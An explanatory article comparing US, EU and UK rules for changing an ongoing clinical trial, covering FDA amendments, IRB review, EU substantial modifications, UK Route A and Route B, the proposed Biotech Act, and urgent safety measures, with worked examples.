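Sponsors use an **information amendment** to send FDA essential information that doesn't belong in any other report, such as new toxicology or chemistry data or notice that they have discontinued a trial. They should file these amendments as necessary but, if feasible, no more than once every 30 days. The amendments also cover manufacturing changes that may look irrelevant to participants. One commenter on the 1983 draft argued that sponsors should not have to report making a drug in larger batches if the formula stayed the same. FDA disagreed because new equipment can change a tablet's hardness, moisture or the way it dissolves, and therefore how much of the drug enters the body.

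The **annual report** is due within 60 days of the anniversary of the date the IND took effect. It gives the number of people who entered, completed or dropped out of each study, and lists all deaths, whether or not the sponsor thinks the drug caused them. It also describes significant phase 1 protocol changes that the sponsor has not already reported in an amendment. If a sponsor makes a phase 1 design change that doesn't affect safety a week after the anniversary, FDA may not learn of it for more than a year.

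FDA explained in 1987 that sponsors may be able to wait even longer to report a small change to the design of a later-phase study, until they submit the finished study in a marketing application. FDA can no longer prevent the change at that point, but it can still judge how the change affected the results, which is enough if the change is truly small.

### The IRB's approval

The IRB's rules have no comparable threshold and are not limited to significant changes or particular phases. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB Functions and Operations* (1981), each IRB must have written procedures to ensure that nobody starts a change in approved research without the IRB's review and approval. The only exception is for changes needed to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to participants.

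A change can therefore be too small for an FDA amendment and still need the IRB's approval. Suppose the investigators in a phase 1 trial want to add a twenty-minute questionnaire about sleep. It does not affect anyone's safety, so it can go in the annual report to FDA. But participants agreed to a trial without it, so the IRB has to approve it before anyone fills it in. FDA noted in 1987 that investigators may have to report some phase 1 changes to the IRB but not to the agency.

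Advarra's *IRB Review of Changes to Previously Approved Research* applies the rule even to a trial site's new telephone number. Advarra sells IRB reviews, so it has a financial interest in this interpretation, but the wording of the regulation supports it. If the number is in an approved consent form, participants may also need it in an emergency, which is a reason to have someone check it.

It would be impractical for an IRB to meet over every small change, such as a new telephone number, so the regulation allows **expedited review** of minor changes made during the period of an existing approval, which lasts a year at most. The chair, or one or more experienced members whom the chair picks, can approve the change without a meeting. They can also ask for alterations, but only the full board can reject the change. The IRB must keep all its members informed of what it approves this way.

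Other changes go to a meeting. More than half of the members must be present, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. A board of nine therefore needs at least five members present and at least three votes in favour, whereas one person may decide under expedited review. Whether a change needs a meeting depends on whether it is "minor", which the section on expedited review does not define. Somebody has to judge each case, as with "substantial" in the EU. In the US, this judgement affects only how the IRB reviews the change, whereas a change that an EU sponsor wrongly classes as non-substantial may get no independent review.

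The IRB can also suspend or end its approval if the investigators do not follow its requirements or if the research leads to unexpected serious harm. It must promptly tell FDA when it does so.

### The five-day notice for device studies

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplemental applications*, the sponsor of a medical device trial normally needs FDA's approval, and the IRB's where appropriate, before it changes the investigational plan. This is closer to the EU system than to the US rules for drug trials. The sponsor can still make certain changes first and notify FDA within five working days.

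Congress introduced this route in 1997, as FDA explained in its proposal FDA's *Medical Devices; Investigational Device Exemptions*, and FDA's final rule took effect in February 1999. A change to the protocol qualifies if it does not affect any of the following:

- the validity of the data, or the balance of risk and benefit on which FDA based its approval
- the scientific soundness of the plan
- the rights, safety or welfare of participants

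A change to the device itself qualifies if it responds to information gathered during the study and does not significantly alter the device's design or basic operation. For example, if clinics testing a glucose sensor report that its cable catches on clothing, the sponsor might supply a shorter one.

The sponsor must base its decision on what the regulation calls "credible information". For a protocol change, this means documents supporting the conclusion that the change does not significantly affect the study design or planned statistical analysis, and does not affect participants' rights, safety or welfare. The documents can include published research, an investigator's recommendation or data from the trial. The notice must describe the change, assess its effect on the design and analysis, and summarise the evidence.

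The period starts when the sponsor tells an investigator to change the protocol, or when it sends out the altered device. If the sponsor instructs a clinic on a Thursday, the notice is due by the following Thursday, assuming no public holiday. The exemption removes only the need for FDA's prior approval, so the IRB still has to agree to the change first.

The conditions are not entirely consistent. The main test excludes protocol changes that have any effect on the plan's scientific soundness, while the definition of credible information requires only evidence of no *significant* impact on the design or statistics. A sponsor that moves a follow-up visit by two days could probably meet the second standard but might struggle to prove that the change has no effect at all. The stricter wording is the actual condition, so a careful sponsor would start from it.

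Sponsors can wait to report some minor changes until the annual progress report, including those to monitoring procedures, labelling and consent materials. These changes must meet the same three conditions as a protocol change under the five-day route.

The five-day notice has one advantage over the EU's treatment of non-substantial modifications. An EU sponsor records such a change but does not have to explain why it needed no approval, whereas an American device sponsor must send FDA its written reasons within days, while they are still easy to check. If FDA disagrees, it can raise the matter with the sponsor soon after the change instead of discovering it years later in an inspection.

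### One blood test under both systems

Suppose a sponsor is running a phase 2 drug trial and wants to add a monthly blood test for early signs of liver damage. Nobody is in immediate danger, so the emergency exceptions do not apply.

In the United States, a sponsor that adds a test for a side effect has to file a protocol amendment, because the regulation lists such a test as an example of a change that requires one. A commenter on the 1983 draft objected that such a test could only make participants safer. FDA replied in 1987 that it had to review significant changes independently even when they were meant to improve safety, and that filing an amendment did not delay the change. FDA does not have to do anything before the test begins, but the IRB must approve it before the first extra sample is taken, perhaps by expedited review if it regards the change as minor.

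In the EU, the sponsor first has to decide whether the test is a substantial modification. The European Commission considers that extra blood samples can be enough to make it one, so the sponsor would probably apply for approval.

| | US drug trial | EU trial, test is substantial | EU trial, test is not substantial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sponsor does | Files an amendment with FDA and seeks IRB approval | Applies through the EU database | Records the change, or updates the database if supervisors need to know |
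| Must the medicines authority agree first? | No | Yes | No |
| Must an ethics committee review it first? | Yes, and the IRB must approve it | Yes, as part of the national procedure | No |
| What the authority can do if it objects | Order a clinical hold | Refuse the application | Take corrective measures |

The American sponsor can usually start the monthly test sooner, since it needs only the IRB's decision. For a smaller change, the EU sponsor may be able to start sooner. Suppose the laboratory already draws blood every month and the sponsor only wants to measure one more liver enzyme in the same tube. Participants give no extra blood, and if the result is unlikely to make a significant difference to their safety or to the trial's scientific value, an EU sponsor can class the change as not substantial and begin the same day. The American sponsor is still adding a test to monitor a side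 effect, so it has to file the amendment and wait for the IRB.

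## How long approval takes, and the faster routes

EU authorities have 49 days to decide on an application for a substantial modification if the file is complete and they have no questions about it. They have up to 95 days if they find the file incomplete and later have questions about its content. The sponsor may also have to wait before applying, because the authorities mostly handle a trial's applications one at a time. The UK has had a faster route for some substantial changes since April 2026, and the European Commission has proposed shorter time limits and overlapping applications for the EU.

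### From submission to decision in the EU

Articles 15 to 24 of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* set out the approval procedure. One of the countries where the trial runs, called the reporting member state, leads the review of Part I, the part of the file that is assessed jointly. The same country led the review of the original application.

After the sponsor submits the application, the reporting state has six days to validate it, which means checking that the change concerns Part I and that no document is missing. If the reporting state finds a fault, it gives the sponsor up to ten days to correct it and then takes up to five days to check again. Validation can therefore last up to 21 days, which is also the maximum given in *Validation of substantial modification part I* by the Dutch committee, CCMO.

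The reporting state then has 38 days to write its assessment. In a trial with several countries, it spends the first 19 days on a draft, all the countries comment over the next 12, and it finishes the report in the last seven. If it has questions for the sponsor, it can add up to 31 days: 12 for the sponsor to answer, 12 for the countries to review the answer together, and seven to finish the report. Each country then has five days to announce its decision.

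| Stage | Days if nothing goes wrong | Maximum days |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 6 | 21 |
| Assessment | 38 | 38 |
| Questions and answers | 0 | 31 |
| Decision | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 49 | 95 |

Both totals are upper limits. A recital to *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) rejects minimum approval times, so an authority may answer sooner. For gene and cell therapies and some other biotechnological medicines, the reporting state can take another 50 days to consult experts, which raises the maximum to 145 days.

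If the change concerns only Part II, such as a new hospital, each country assesses it separately. The decision is then due within the assessment period instead of five days after it, so the limits are 44 and 90 days. When an application covers both parts, the two assessments run at the same time and the totals in the table apply.

The European Commission expects the authorities to have time for only one request for information, and asks them to limit it to critical issues. The sponsor then has at most 12 days to answer every question and supply any revised documents the answers require. For example, if a sponsor wants to change a tablet's coating and the reporting state asks for data on the new tablets after a month in storage, the sponsor cannot meet the deadline unless it has already done that test. If the sponsor does not answer at all, the application lapses in every country and the sponsor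 has to apply again.

When the authorities do not respond in time, the sponsor usually benefits. If the reporting state does not respond during validation, the application counts as complete. If a country misses its five-day limit for a decision on Part I, the reporting state's conclusion becomes that country's decision, whether it is an approval or a refusal. For a change to Part II alone, no response counts as approval. However, the five days start when the reporting state submits its report, and the Regulation sets no default for when it fails to do so, so the sponsor has to keep waiting.

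A country can reject a change that the reporting state found acceptable, but only on limited grounds. It can do so if it considers that participants would get worse treatment than is normal there or that the change breaks certain national laws, or if the country raised a concern about safety or the data during the joint review. It must also refuse if an ethics committee gives a negative opinion that is valid for the whole country. The sponsor can appeal against any of these refusals. If the reporting state itself finds the change unacceptable, its conclusion binds all the countries, and the European Commission holds that the sponsor cannot appeal against it.

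### Why changes have to queue

The European Commission infers that the authorities cannot assess a modification while another application for the same trial is open, because a modification comes after a decision. This keeps the documents stable, so all the assessors judge the same trial.

A sponsor can't apply to change Part I until every country in the trial has finished with every earlier application. Suppose a trial runs in six countries and the sponsor has asked one of them to approve a new hospital. Until that country decides, which may take 90 days, the sponsor can't apply to change the protocol in any of the six. To change Part II, the sponsor has to wait only for open applications in the same country. The Commission applies the same rules to supervision-relevant changes, so the sponsor may have to wait to enter even a new telephone number in the database.

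The queue can also leave doctors in different trials of one drug working from different versions of the investigator's brochure for some months. A sponsor with new safety data can update the brochure for all its trials of the drug in a single application, but it has to leave out any trial with an assessment still open.

### Two changes three weeks apart

In a hypothetical trial in six countries, the sponsor applies on 2 March 2026 to make a substantial change to the tablet's coating. The new coating contains lactose, so the application covers both the drug's dossier in Part I and the patient information in Part II. On 23 March the sponsor learns from another trial that people with weak kidneys clear the drug slowly and decides to exclude them, which is also a substantial change.

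The table gives the last date for each decision, ignoring weekends and holidays. In the first two rows, the sponsor applies for the kidney exclusion on the day it receives the last decision on the coating.

| How the sponsor applies | Coating | Kidney exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, no problems | 20 April | 8 June |
| Separately, maximum times | 5 June | 8 September |
| Together on 23 March, no problems | 11 May | 11 May |
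| Together on 23 March, maximum times | 26 June | 26 June |

If the authorities could have assessed the kidney exclusion from 23 March, they would have had to decide by 11 May. Waiting for the coating decision adds four weeks even when nothing goes wrong, and more if one country has a question about the patient information. The other five countries would decide on the coating by 20 April, but that country could take until 21 May. The sponsor could not apply for the kidney exclusion in any country until then, and a review without questions would last until 9 July.

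To submit the changes together, the sponsor can withdraw the coating application on 23 March and file a new one that covers both, an option the European Commission mentions. The coating change is then approved 21 days later than it would have been, and the kidney exclusion 28 days earlier. If a review takes *T* days and the changes are *g* days apart, bundling delays the earlier change by *g* days and brings the later one forward by *T* − *g* days. A sponsor that cares equally about both should bundle them when *g* is less than half of *T*. This limit is about 24 days for a 49-day review and 47 for a 95-day one, so bundling makes sense over longer gaps when reviews are slower.

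When changes are bundled, a question about lactose also delays the kidney exclusion, and because each country gives a single decision on the application, a serious objection to the coating could get both refused. A sponsor that expects more changes soon may also hold back one that is ready so that it can bundle them. If patients with weak kidneys are in danger, though, the sponsor can exclude them immediately as an urgent safety measure and apply for the modification once pending applications have been decided.

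### The UK's four categories

New rules for changing a trial came into force in the UK on 28 April 2026. The medicines authority there is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which decides jointly with an ethics committee. The official guidance, *Clinical trials for medicines*, divides changes into four categories, and the sponsor finds the right one with at most two questions:

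1. Is the change likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights, or on the reliability or robustness of the data?
2. If so, is it on the list of Route B modifications? A listed change follows **Route B** and any other follows **Route A**.
3. If not, is it on the list of important details? A listed change is a **modification of an important detail** and any other is a **minor modification**.

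The first question closely follows the EU definition, but the UK splits substantial modifications into Route A and Route B and uses closed lists for two of its categories. A higher dose goes through Route A, and a change to the list of other medicines that participants may take goes through Route B. A sponsor reports a modification of an important detail after making it and pays no fee. It records a minor modification and mentions it in the cover letter of its next application for a substantial modification.

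The British category of important details resembles the EU's supervision-relevant changes but also includes some changes that need approval in the EU. For example, a British sponsor can add a trial location and report it afterwards if there are no additional documents to submit.

For Route A, the authorities check the file within seven days and decide within the next 35, for a total of 42 days. If they do not approve the change, the sponsor has one chance to respond, within 60 days, and the authorities answer within ten. The British maximum is therefore 112 days, compared with 95 in the EU, but the authorities themselves can use only 52 days in the UK, compared with 73 in the EU. The British sponsor's 60 days also leave time for that month-long storage test.

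For Route B, the MHRA checks only whether the change qualifies and, if it does, gives automatic approval within 14 days of validation. The ethics committee has no faster route, so if it has to review the change, the sponsor must wait for the joint decision, which can still take 35 days. Route B therefore saves time only when no ethics opinion is needed or the committee is quick, and otherwise mainly spares the MHRA a full review.

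### When a change loses Route B

A listed change does not qualify if the sponsor knows of a significant safety concern about the drug that has arisen since the trial was approved. The sponsor must first make reasonable enquiries to check for one. After the kidney finding in the example above, a British sponsor would probably have to use Route A even for an unrelated change to the permitted medicines.

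Some entries on the list have conditions. New toxicity data qualify for Route B unless they require a change to the protocol for safety reasons. In a trial that uses a licensed drug as its licence describes, the sponsor can use Route B to change the number of safety contacts with participants, unless the change responds to a new safety concern. If any change in an application needs Route A, the whole application must go through Route A.

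If the MHRA finds that an application does not qualify for Route B, it tells the sponsor within 14 days and moves the application to Route A. The 35-day limit still runs from validation, so a sponsor loses little time by trying Route B when unsure whether a change qualifies. The MHRA can also fully review a change that does qualify, and it may audit how sponsors use the scheme. Submitting a Route B change under Route A can cause a longer delay, because the authorities may reject it as invalid and the sponsor then has to resubmit it.

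### A new main objective

The Route B list includes a change to a trial's primary objective. In the EU, such a change creates a new trial, which the authorities can take about 106 days to authorise, according to the law firm Sidley's newsletter, *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025). In the UK, the MHRA may have to approve the same change automatically within three weeks of submission.

The gap is smaller in practice than these figures show. A new objective usually also needs a new primary endpoint, and if that change significantly affects the trial's scientific value, the whole application would go to Route A. *Clinical trials for medicines* also asks sponsors to consider whether a modification is so large that it makes a new trial, though it does not explain how this fits with the Route B entry.

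The entry matters most when the objective changes but the measurements stay the same. Suppose a sponsor planned to show that a new antibiotic cures more patients than an old one, but now wants to show only that it is not much worse. The sponsor still counts cured patients, but the trial now needs a margin, which sets how much worse the new drug can be. If the sponsor has seen that the new drug cures four percentage points fewer patients, it can choose a margin wide enough for the drug to pass. Design changes with a significant impact on the statistics are on the Route B list too, so the MHRA might never examine that margin.

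One can defend the British approach because the patients take the same drug at the same dose, so the pharmacological risk has not changed, and the ethics committee can still ask whether the new aim justifies that risk. But a medicines authority has the statisticians best placed to spot a badly chosen margin. Although the EU's approach is slow for a small change of aim, it gets the science reviewed again.

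### Relying on approvals from abroad

A British sponsor can also use Route B when the authorities in the EU, the wider European Economic Area or the United States have already reviewed and approved all the changes. The UK application must contain the same versions of the documents and nothing specific to the UK. First-in-human trials do not qualify. The sponsor names the foreign authority and supplies evidence of the approval, its date and any conditions.

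This works reasonably well for European approvals. For changes to Part I, the reporting state wrote an assessment even where some countries approved them by not responding.

American changes fit this route less well because FDA does not approve protocol amendments. The UK instead accepts confirmation that 30 days have passed since the sponsor filed the amendment and that FDA has not ordered a clinical hold. The evidence rules also refer to a required waiting period, but US law imposes none on an ordinary amendment. Thirty days without a hold is some evidence that FDA saw no serious danger, but FDA may not have read the amendment yet. The UK does not ask for the IRB's approval, which is the only approval the change needed in the US.

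Relying on a foreign review may also not be quick. A sponsor that files an amendment with FDA and an application with the MHRA on the same day gets a Route A decision within 42 days. If it waits 30 days for the American evidence and then uses Route B, the whole process may take 51 days, even without an ethics review. An EU approval takes up to 49 days when all goes well, and the British procedure can add another 21. Reliance therefore suits sponsors that bring a change to the UK some time after making it elsewhere, but saves little time for those that apply everywhere at once.

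### What the Biotech Act would change

The European Commission's proposal for a European Biotech Act, COM(2025) 1022, would remove much of the EU queue. Article 58 would amend the clinical trials rules, and the Council of the EU's marked-up text shows a new Article 16a on "parallel" substantial modifications. A sponsor could apply for one modification while the authorities are still assessing another, if the two concern distinct and independent parts of the file and the authorities can assess them at the same time.

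The coating and the kidney exclusion would probably pass this test. If the earlier change had been a higher dose, the reporting state might refuse, because the dose affects how much of the drug weak kidneys have to clear. Because the proposal does not define "independent", many changes to one protocol could be open to argument.

The time limits would also be shorter. The assessment period would start at submission instead of after validation, and the reporting state would have 28 days to finish its report. Questions could add up to 14 days, including up to seven for the sponsor to reply. With five days for the decision, the total would be 33 days without questions and 47 with them. Sidley describes this as a cut from 96 days to 47, although the limits in the present articles add up to 95. In the dated example, the decision on the kidney exclusion would be due on 25 April instead of 8 June.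 The extra 50 days for gene and cell therapies and other biotechnological medicines would also be removed.

Part of the time saved would come from giving the other member states three days to comment on the draft report, down from 12. They would also lose the right to reject a change because of their own concerns about safety or the data. They could still refuse a change that would give participants worse treatment than normal or conflict with national law, but only if they had raised the point during those three days. A negative opinion from an ethics committee could also still force a refusal. If a country's pharmacologists saw a danger that the reporting state had missed, the country would therefore have to persuade the reporting state or rely on its own ethics committee.

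In *Strengthening Europe's biotechnology ecosystem through a competitive and coherent Biotech Act* (2026), EFPIA, the European trade association for drug companies, welcomes the proposed parallel modifications because sponsors have had to bundle changes and decide which to submit first. It argues that they would also help safety updates arrive on time, which fits the kidney example. According to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, EFPIA wants lawmakers to cut trial approval times further than the Commission proposed.

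Member states have reason to be more cautious, since their authorities would have to meet the new deadlines. Jana Hlaváčová of the Czech health ministry, quoted in Metro.cz's *Biotech Act*, supports faster and better coordinated approval but wants countries to keep their influence in joint procedures. She also warns that authorities will need enough capacity to meet the deadlines.

The Act was still a proposal in autumn 2026, so sponsors planning changes for the coming year have to allow for the current queue. Negotiations between the EU institutions had not properly begun in June, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* (2026). The position that the Council agreed that month was on a companion directive about genetically modified microorganisms and organ processing, according to The National Law Review's *Council of the EU Agrees on Mandate on Measures to Advance Biotechnology* (2026).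 When national officials met on 9 and 10 July to discuss Article 58, the agenda from the Council of the EU (2026) covered the authorisation of new trials but not the articles on substantial modifications.

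## Urgent safety measures: acting first and reporting afterwards

A sponsor that finds its participants in danger does not have to wait for any of these approvals. In the EU, it must protect them at once and tell the authorities within seven days of doing so. The American and British rules also let people change a trial first and report afterwards, but only to protect participants from an immediate hazard, a narrower condition than the EU's.

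### The duty in Article 54

Article 54 of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* requires the sponsor and the investigator to take appropriate measures to protect participants when an unexpected event is likely to seriously affect the balance of benefit and risk. The sponsor must also report the event and the measures to every EU country concerned through the EU database, without undue delay and no later than seven days after taking the measures.

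Article 54 allows urgent safety measures without the usual approval, but it also requires them. Suppose a sponsor learns that its drug causes dangerous heart rhythms, applies for a substantial modification to lower the dose, and keeps giving the old dose until the authorities decide. The sponsor has broken Article 54, even though it followed the ordinary procedure for changing a dose. The duty also applies to the investigator, so a doctor who sees a participant collapse cannot simply leave the decision to the sponsor.

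The European Commission also lists safety problems other than side effects in participants that may call for urgent measures, such as a new animal study in which the drug causes cancer, or a drug's failure to work against a life-threatening disease. Even if an ineffective drug is harmless in itself, patients who take it may be going without a better treatment.

The word "unexpected" is harder to apply when the protocol already mentions the danger. If liver inflammation is a listed risk, one case is expected, but ten cases in a month may not be. The British guidance on safety reports, *Clinical trials for medicines*, treats a report as unexpected if it adds significant information on how often a known serious reaction occurs or how severe it is. That definition is for reports of individual reactions, but it is also a sensible way to read Article 54. Otherwise a sponsor could avoid the duty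 by listing every imaginable harm in the protocol.

The seven-day reporting period starts when the sponsor takes the measures, not when the event occurs, so a sponsor that waits two weeks to act also has a deadline two weeks later. Article 53 of the Regulation closes most of this gap by requiring the sponsor to report an unexpected event that affects the benefit-risk balance within 15 days of learning of it, even if the sponsor has not yet acted.

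Under Article 54, the rules on substantial modifications and safety reporting still apply. A sponsor that lowers the dose after an unexpected fatal reaction therefore has to notify the authorities of the urgent measure, report the reaction, and later apply to make the new dose permanent.

### Rennes under the present rule

The Rennes trial took place under older law. The report reached the French agency on 14 January 2016, three days after dosing stopped, and the inspectors counted BIAL's delay as a major failing. Article 54's seven-day limit would have given BIAL until 18 January. The inspectors could still make the same criticism today, because Article 54 also requires sponsors to report "without undue delay", and a sponsor can usually report a volunteer in hospital well within seven days.

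Whether Article 54 would have required the clinic to postpone the sixth dose, which it gave the morning after the first volunteer went into hospital, is less clear. Nobody knew then that the drug was the cause, and the article's word "likely" means more than "possible". But no earlier group had taken such a high daily dose repeatedly, healthy volunteers get no medical benefit that could outweigh a serious risk, and postponing one dose by a day would not have harmed them. It makes sense to act on weak evidence in a trial of this kind, but doctors would want more evidence before stopping treatment in a cancer trial, where a missed dose might let a tumour grow.

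### The American exception

Under section 312.30(b)(2)(ii) of the US federal regulations, the sponsor of a drug trial can immediately make a protocol change intended to eliminate an "apparent immediate hazard" to participants. The sponsor must afterwards notify FDA through a protocol amendment, and the IRB must also receive notice. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reprints this rule for its researchers in *Need to Make Changes (Amendments)?*. The same exception appears in section 312.66, where investigators promise not to change the research without IRB approval, and in section 56.108, which sets rules for IRBs.

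The words "intended" and "apparent" protect people who act in good faith on a false alarm. If a sponsor stops the infusions because three participants faint within an hour, the exception still applies even if the cause turns out to be a broken air conditioner.

In practice, hospitals read the word "eliminate" more generously than its literal meaning, which looks stricter because a lower dose often reduces a danger without removing it. CHOP gives the example of altering a patient's treatment to "treat or mitigate" a drug reaction. It also allows staff to stop taking blood samples from a patient whose veins they can no longer use, even though this is not a life-threatening problem.

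Convenience does not count as a hazard, so if a patient wants to come a week late because of a holiday, CHOP requires the sponsor and the IRB to agree beforehand, even though the change affects one person once. If the investigators keep asking for the same exception, the IRB will tell them to amend the protocol.

The reporting deadlines are hard to find. Section 312.30 requires the sponsor to send FDA the amendment "subsequently" but sets no deadline. FDA will often hear of the danger sooner through safety reports, because sponsors must report unexpected fatal or life-threatening suspected reactions within seven days. For the IRB, section 312.30 refers to section 56.104(c), which covers a different situation. It lets a doctor give a patient an unapproved product in an emergency without IRB review, provided that the doctor reports this within five working days. Any later use of the product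 at the same institution needs IRB review.

Most urgent changes to a trial stop or reduce the use of a drug, so apart from its deadline, section 56.104(c) fits them badly. Section 312.30 is most naturally read as applying only that deadline. On that reading, the IRB would have to receive notice within five working days, which is about the same as the EU's seven calendar days unless a public holiday intervenes. An investigator can avoid the question by telling the IRB the same day, and section 312.66 requires prompt reports of all changes anyway.

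Under section 312.30, the sponsor "may" act but is not required to. However, under section 312.56, a sponsor that determines that its drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk must discontinue the studies concerned no later than five working days after deciding that they should end. When a risk is less serious but still calls for more than an ordinary change, the American rules leave more to the sponsor's judgement than Article 54 does.

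### The UK and the international guideline

The British regulations of 2004, which the 2026 rules amend, allow the sponsor and investigator to take urgent measures against an immediate hazard to participants' health or safety. Until April 2026, the sponsor had three days to give written notice to the MHRA and the ethics committee. The sponsor now has seven calendar days, according to the Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees ethics committees. The notice has to explain clearly what the sponsor did and why.

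DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe* notes that sponsors must still contact the MHRA within 24 hours, so the authority will usually know about the measure well before the written notice arrives. Sponsors don't have to telephone the ethics committee. Having two deadlines is better than having one, because the MHRA learns of the danger in time to object and the sponsor gets a week to find out what happened before writing its account.

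The new deadline also applies to trials that began under the old rules, unless the sponsor asked to keep the old safety reporting temporarily. MHRA's *Clinical trials regulations transitional arrangements* gave sponsors 60 days to ask, from 29 April to 27 June 2026. If a sponsor had to make a safety report under the old rules before 27 June, it had to ask at that point.

If the measure requires new trial documents, the sponsor submits a modification as soon as possible, marks it as a response to an urgent measure and attaches a copy of the notice. The modification will rarely qualify for the faster Route B, because a new significant safety concern about the drug disqualifies it.

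UK law differs here from the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical principles for medical research. The law firm Burges Salmon reproduces the MHRA's comparison of the two in *MRHA publishes raft of guidance on new UK clinical trial regulations*. The Declaration calls for ethical oversight before a change, whereas UK law allows urgent action without it. Where following the Declaration would undermine the legal safeguards, the MHRA expects sponsors to follow the law and record their reasons. This seems reasonable, because a participant who is having an allergic reaction cannot wait for a committee to meet.

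The international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), allows investigators themselves to deviate from the protocol, but only where necessary to eliminate an immediate hazard. The investigator should then promptly inform the sponsor, and report the hazard and the change to the ethics committee and, where applicable, the authorities. British sponsors and investigators must have regard to the guideline. In the EU, the European Commission holds that the Regulation overrides conflicting guidelines and that the sponsor must make all submissions. A doctor in Lyon can therefore decide alone to stop the drug, but the sponsor has to notify the authorities.

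### Three hard cases

An allergic reaction satisfies all of these rules, but the rules differ on dangers that build up slowly or do not come from the drug.

| Case | EU: unexpected event likely to seriously affect benefit and risk | US: apparent immediate hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Liver damage becomes more frequent over several months | Yes, once the pattern makes a serious effect likely | Yes for patients with dangerous results now, doubtful for the others |
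| A batch of the drug is contaminated | Yes | Yes |
| Flooding closes a hospital | Only if participants lose care or monitoring they need | Only if participants lose care or monitoring they need |

Suppose one patient in a trial of 200 has serious liver damage in the first month, two in the second and four in the third. An EU sponsor can act under Article 54 even though no single day brought an emergency, because the benefit-risk balance can change seriously without any patient being in immediate danger. The US exception clearly covers a patient whose liver is failing, but it is less clear whether it covers a new weekly blood test for the 193 patients who are well.

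This matters less than it seems because the American sponsor can file an amendment and add the test as soon as the IRB agrees. If that takes two weeks and the damage continues at four cases a month, about two more patients will be affected in the meantime. An EU sponsor that had to use the ordinary procedure could wait 49 days, during which six or seven patients would be affected, or 95 days, during which about 13 would be. Europe needs a broad emergency rule more than America does because its ordinary procedure is slower.

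The sponsor still has to decide when the trend is strong enough to act on. A rise from two cases to four could be chance. The protocol can set a threshold in advance, for example by requiring a pause after the fourth case, so that the sponsor doesn't have to debate whether the trend is real.

If a laboratory finds bacteria in a batch of tablets that patients already have at home, the sponsor can clearly tell them to stop taking it. Choosing an "appropriate" measure is harder, because a patient with epilepsy who suddenly stops a drug may have seizures. The sponsor might therefore need to deliver clean tablets or switch the patient to a licensed medicine the same day.

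It can also be unclear whether a sponsor needs approval to restart a halted trial. The European Commission treats a quality defect as a benefit-risk problem, and a sponsor that halts a trial for such a reason needs approval to restart it. The Commission treats a shortage of the drug as an ordinary interruption, after which the sponsor can restart without approval. But a defect can cause a shortage, for example when a sponsor destroys a batch contaminated with bacteria and has nothing to give patients for a month. The sponsor should then apply for approval, because the authorities will want to know how the bacteria got in before anyone takes the next batch.

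The European Medicines Agency's *Sponsor Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) tells sponsors not to report a halt as an urgent safety measure if it has nothing to do with safety. For example, if a hospital floods while it is still recruiting and before anyone there has started treatment, the sponsor can stop recruiting there and file an ordinary notice.

The situation is different if thirty patients at the hospital take a drug that can destroy white blood cells, because they need weekly blood counts and are in danger once the counts stop. The sponsor can stop the drug or immediately send the patients to another hospital, although a new trial site would normally need approval first. Both the European and the American rule should cover this, since neither trigger requires the hazard to come from the drug.

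Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an American sponsor with a flooded site can also ask FDA to waive a requirement, for instance because compliance is impossible. In an emergency, the sponsor can ask by telephone. FDA can agree if noncompliance would not expose participants to a significant and unreasonable risk. The waiver covers only the investigational drug rules, so the sponsor still needs the IRB's approval unless the immediate-hazard exception applies.

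### From the first measure to the restart

In the six-country trial from the previous section, the sponsor applied on 2 March 2026 to change the tablet's coating, and on 23 March it learned that people with weak kidneys clear the drug slowly. Suppose that two such patients are in intensive care. The sponsor takes all patients with weak kidneys off the drug that day and stops recruiting everywhere until it understands the problem.

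| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 23 March 2026 | The sponsor takes the measures |
| 30 March | Last day to notify the urgent safety measure |
| 7 April | Last day to notify the temporary halt |
| 20 April | Last day for the coating decision if all goes well; the sponsor applies to restart |
| 8 June | Last day for the restart decision if the authorities have no questions |
| 23 March 2028 | The trial counts as over if it has not resumed |

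A **temporary halt** is an interruption that the protocol does not provide for, after which the sponsor intends to resume the trial. It can affect recruitment alone or treatment as well. Under the Regulation, sponsors have 15 days to give notice of the halt but must still give notice of the urgent measure within seven, so most would probably send both together.

The sponsor can do all of this while the application for the coating is still open. The European Commission tells sponsors to take the urgent measure and notify it even while the authorities are assessing something else. Only the later substantial modification has to wait until that assessment is finished. The sponsor can still apply during the halt, and the European Medicines Agency confirms that sponsors can also keep sending safety notices. But if a trial runs in only one country, the sponsor cannot enter a supervision-relevant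 change until the trial has restarted.

During the halt, the sponsor must continue to follow up the patients while it works out what went wrong. To restart the trial, it applies for a substantial modification and submits the results of that analysis, a new assessment of benefit and risk, and its precautions, which in this example would include a kidney test before the first dose. Recruitment stops for 77 days even if everything goes well.

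The sponsor could shorten this by withdrawing the coating application. The time saved depends on when the coating decision is due. If the kidney analysis is ready on 13 April and the coating decision is due on 20 April, withdrawing saves a week. If the reviewers have asked questions about the coating and can take until 5 June, it saves up to 53 days.

The sponsor could have chosen a narrower measure, excluding patients with weak kidneys and recruiting everyone else as before. This would probably not have been a temporary halt, because recruitment and treatment would have continued, so there would have been no restart to approve. The sponsor would still have needed approval for the new exclusion criterion, but could have applied it in the meantime to protect patients. A full halt is safer when nobody yet knows who is at risk, but it is easier to start than to end, which may discourage some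 sponsors from calling one.

A halt for reasons that don't affect benefit and risk is simpler to end, because the sponsor only has to report the restart within 15 days. If the sponsor stops recruiting only because it can't find patients, it reports an end of recruitment and can reopen recruitment later with another notice. The same applies to a recruitment pause planned in the protocol.

A sponsor that needs more than two years to restart a trial can ask for a later date, but it must apply before the two years are over. If it ends the trial instead, it must report the early end and any follow-up of the patients, within 15 days if the reason is safety. It must normally also submit a summary of the results within a year.

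### When the authority disagrees

In the EU, a country that thinks the sponsor has done too little can suspend the trial or revoke its authorisation. After a suspension, the sponsor doesn't also have to notify a temporary halt. It applies for the substantial modification the country asks for, and the country then restores the authorisation. A revocation ends the trial in that country, and the sponsor has to report the end and submit the results.

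Each country takes such measures on its own territory, so one could suspend the kidney trial while the other five let it continue. But all six must consider the new exclusion criterion together, because it changes the protocol.

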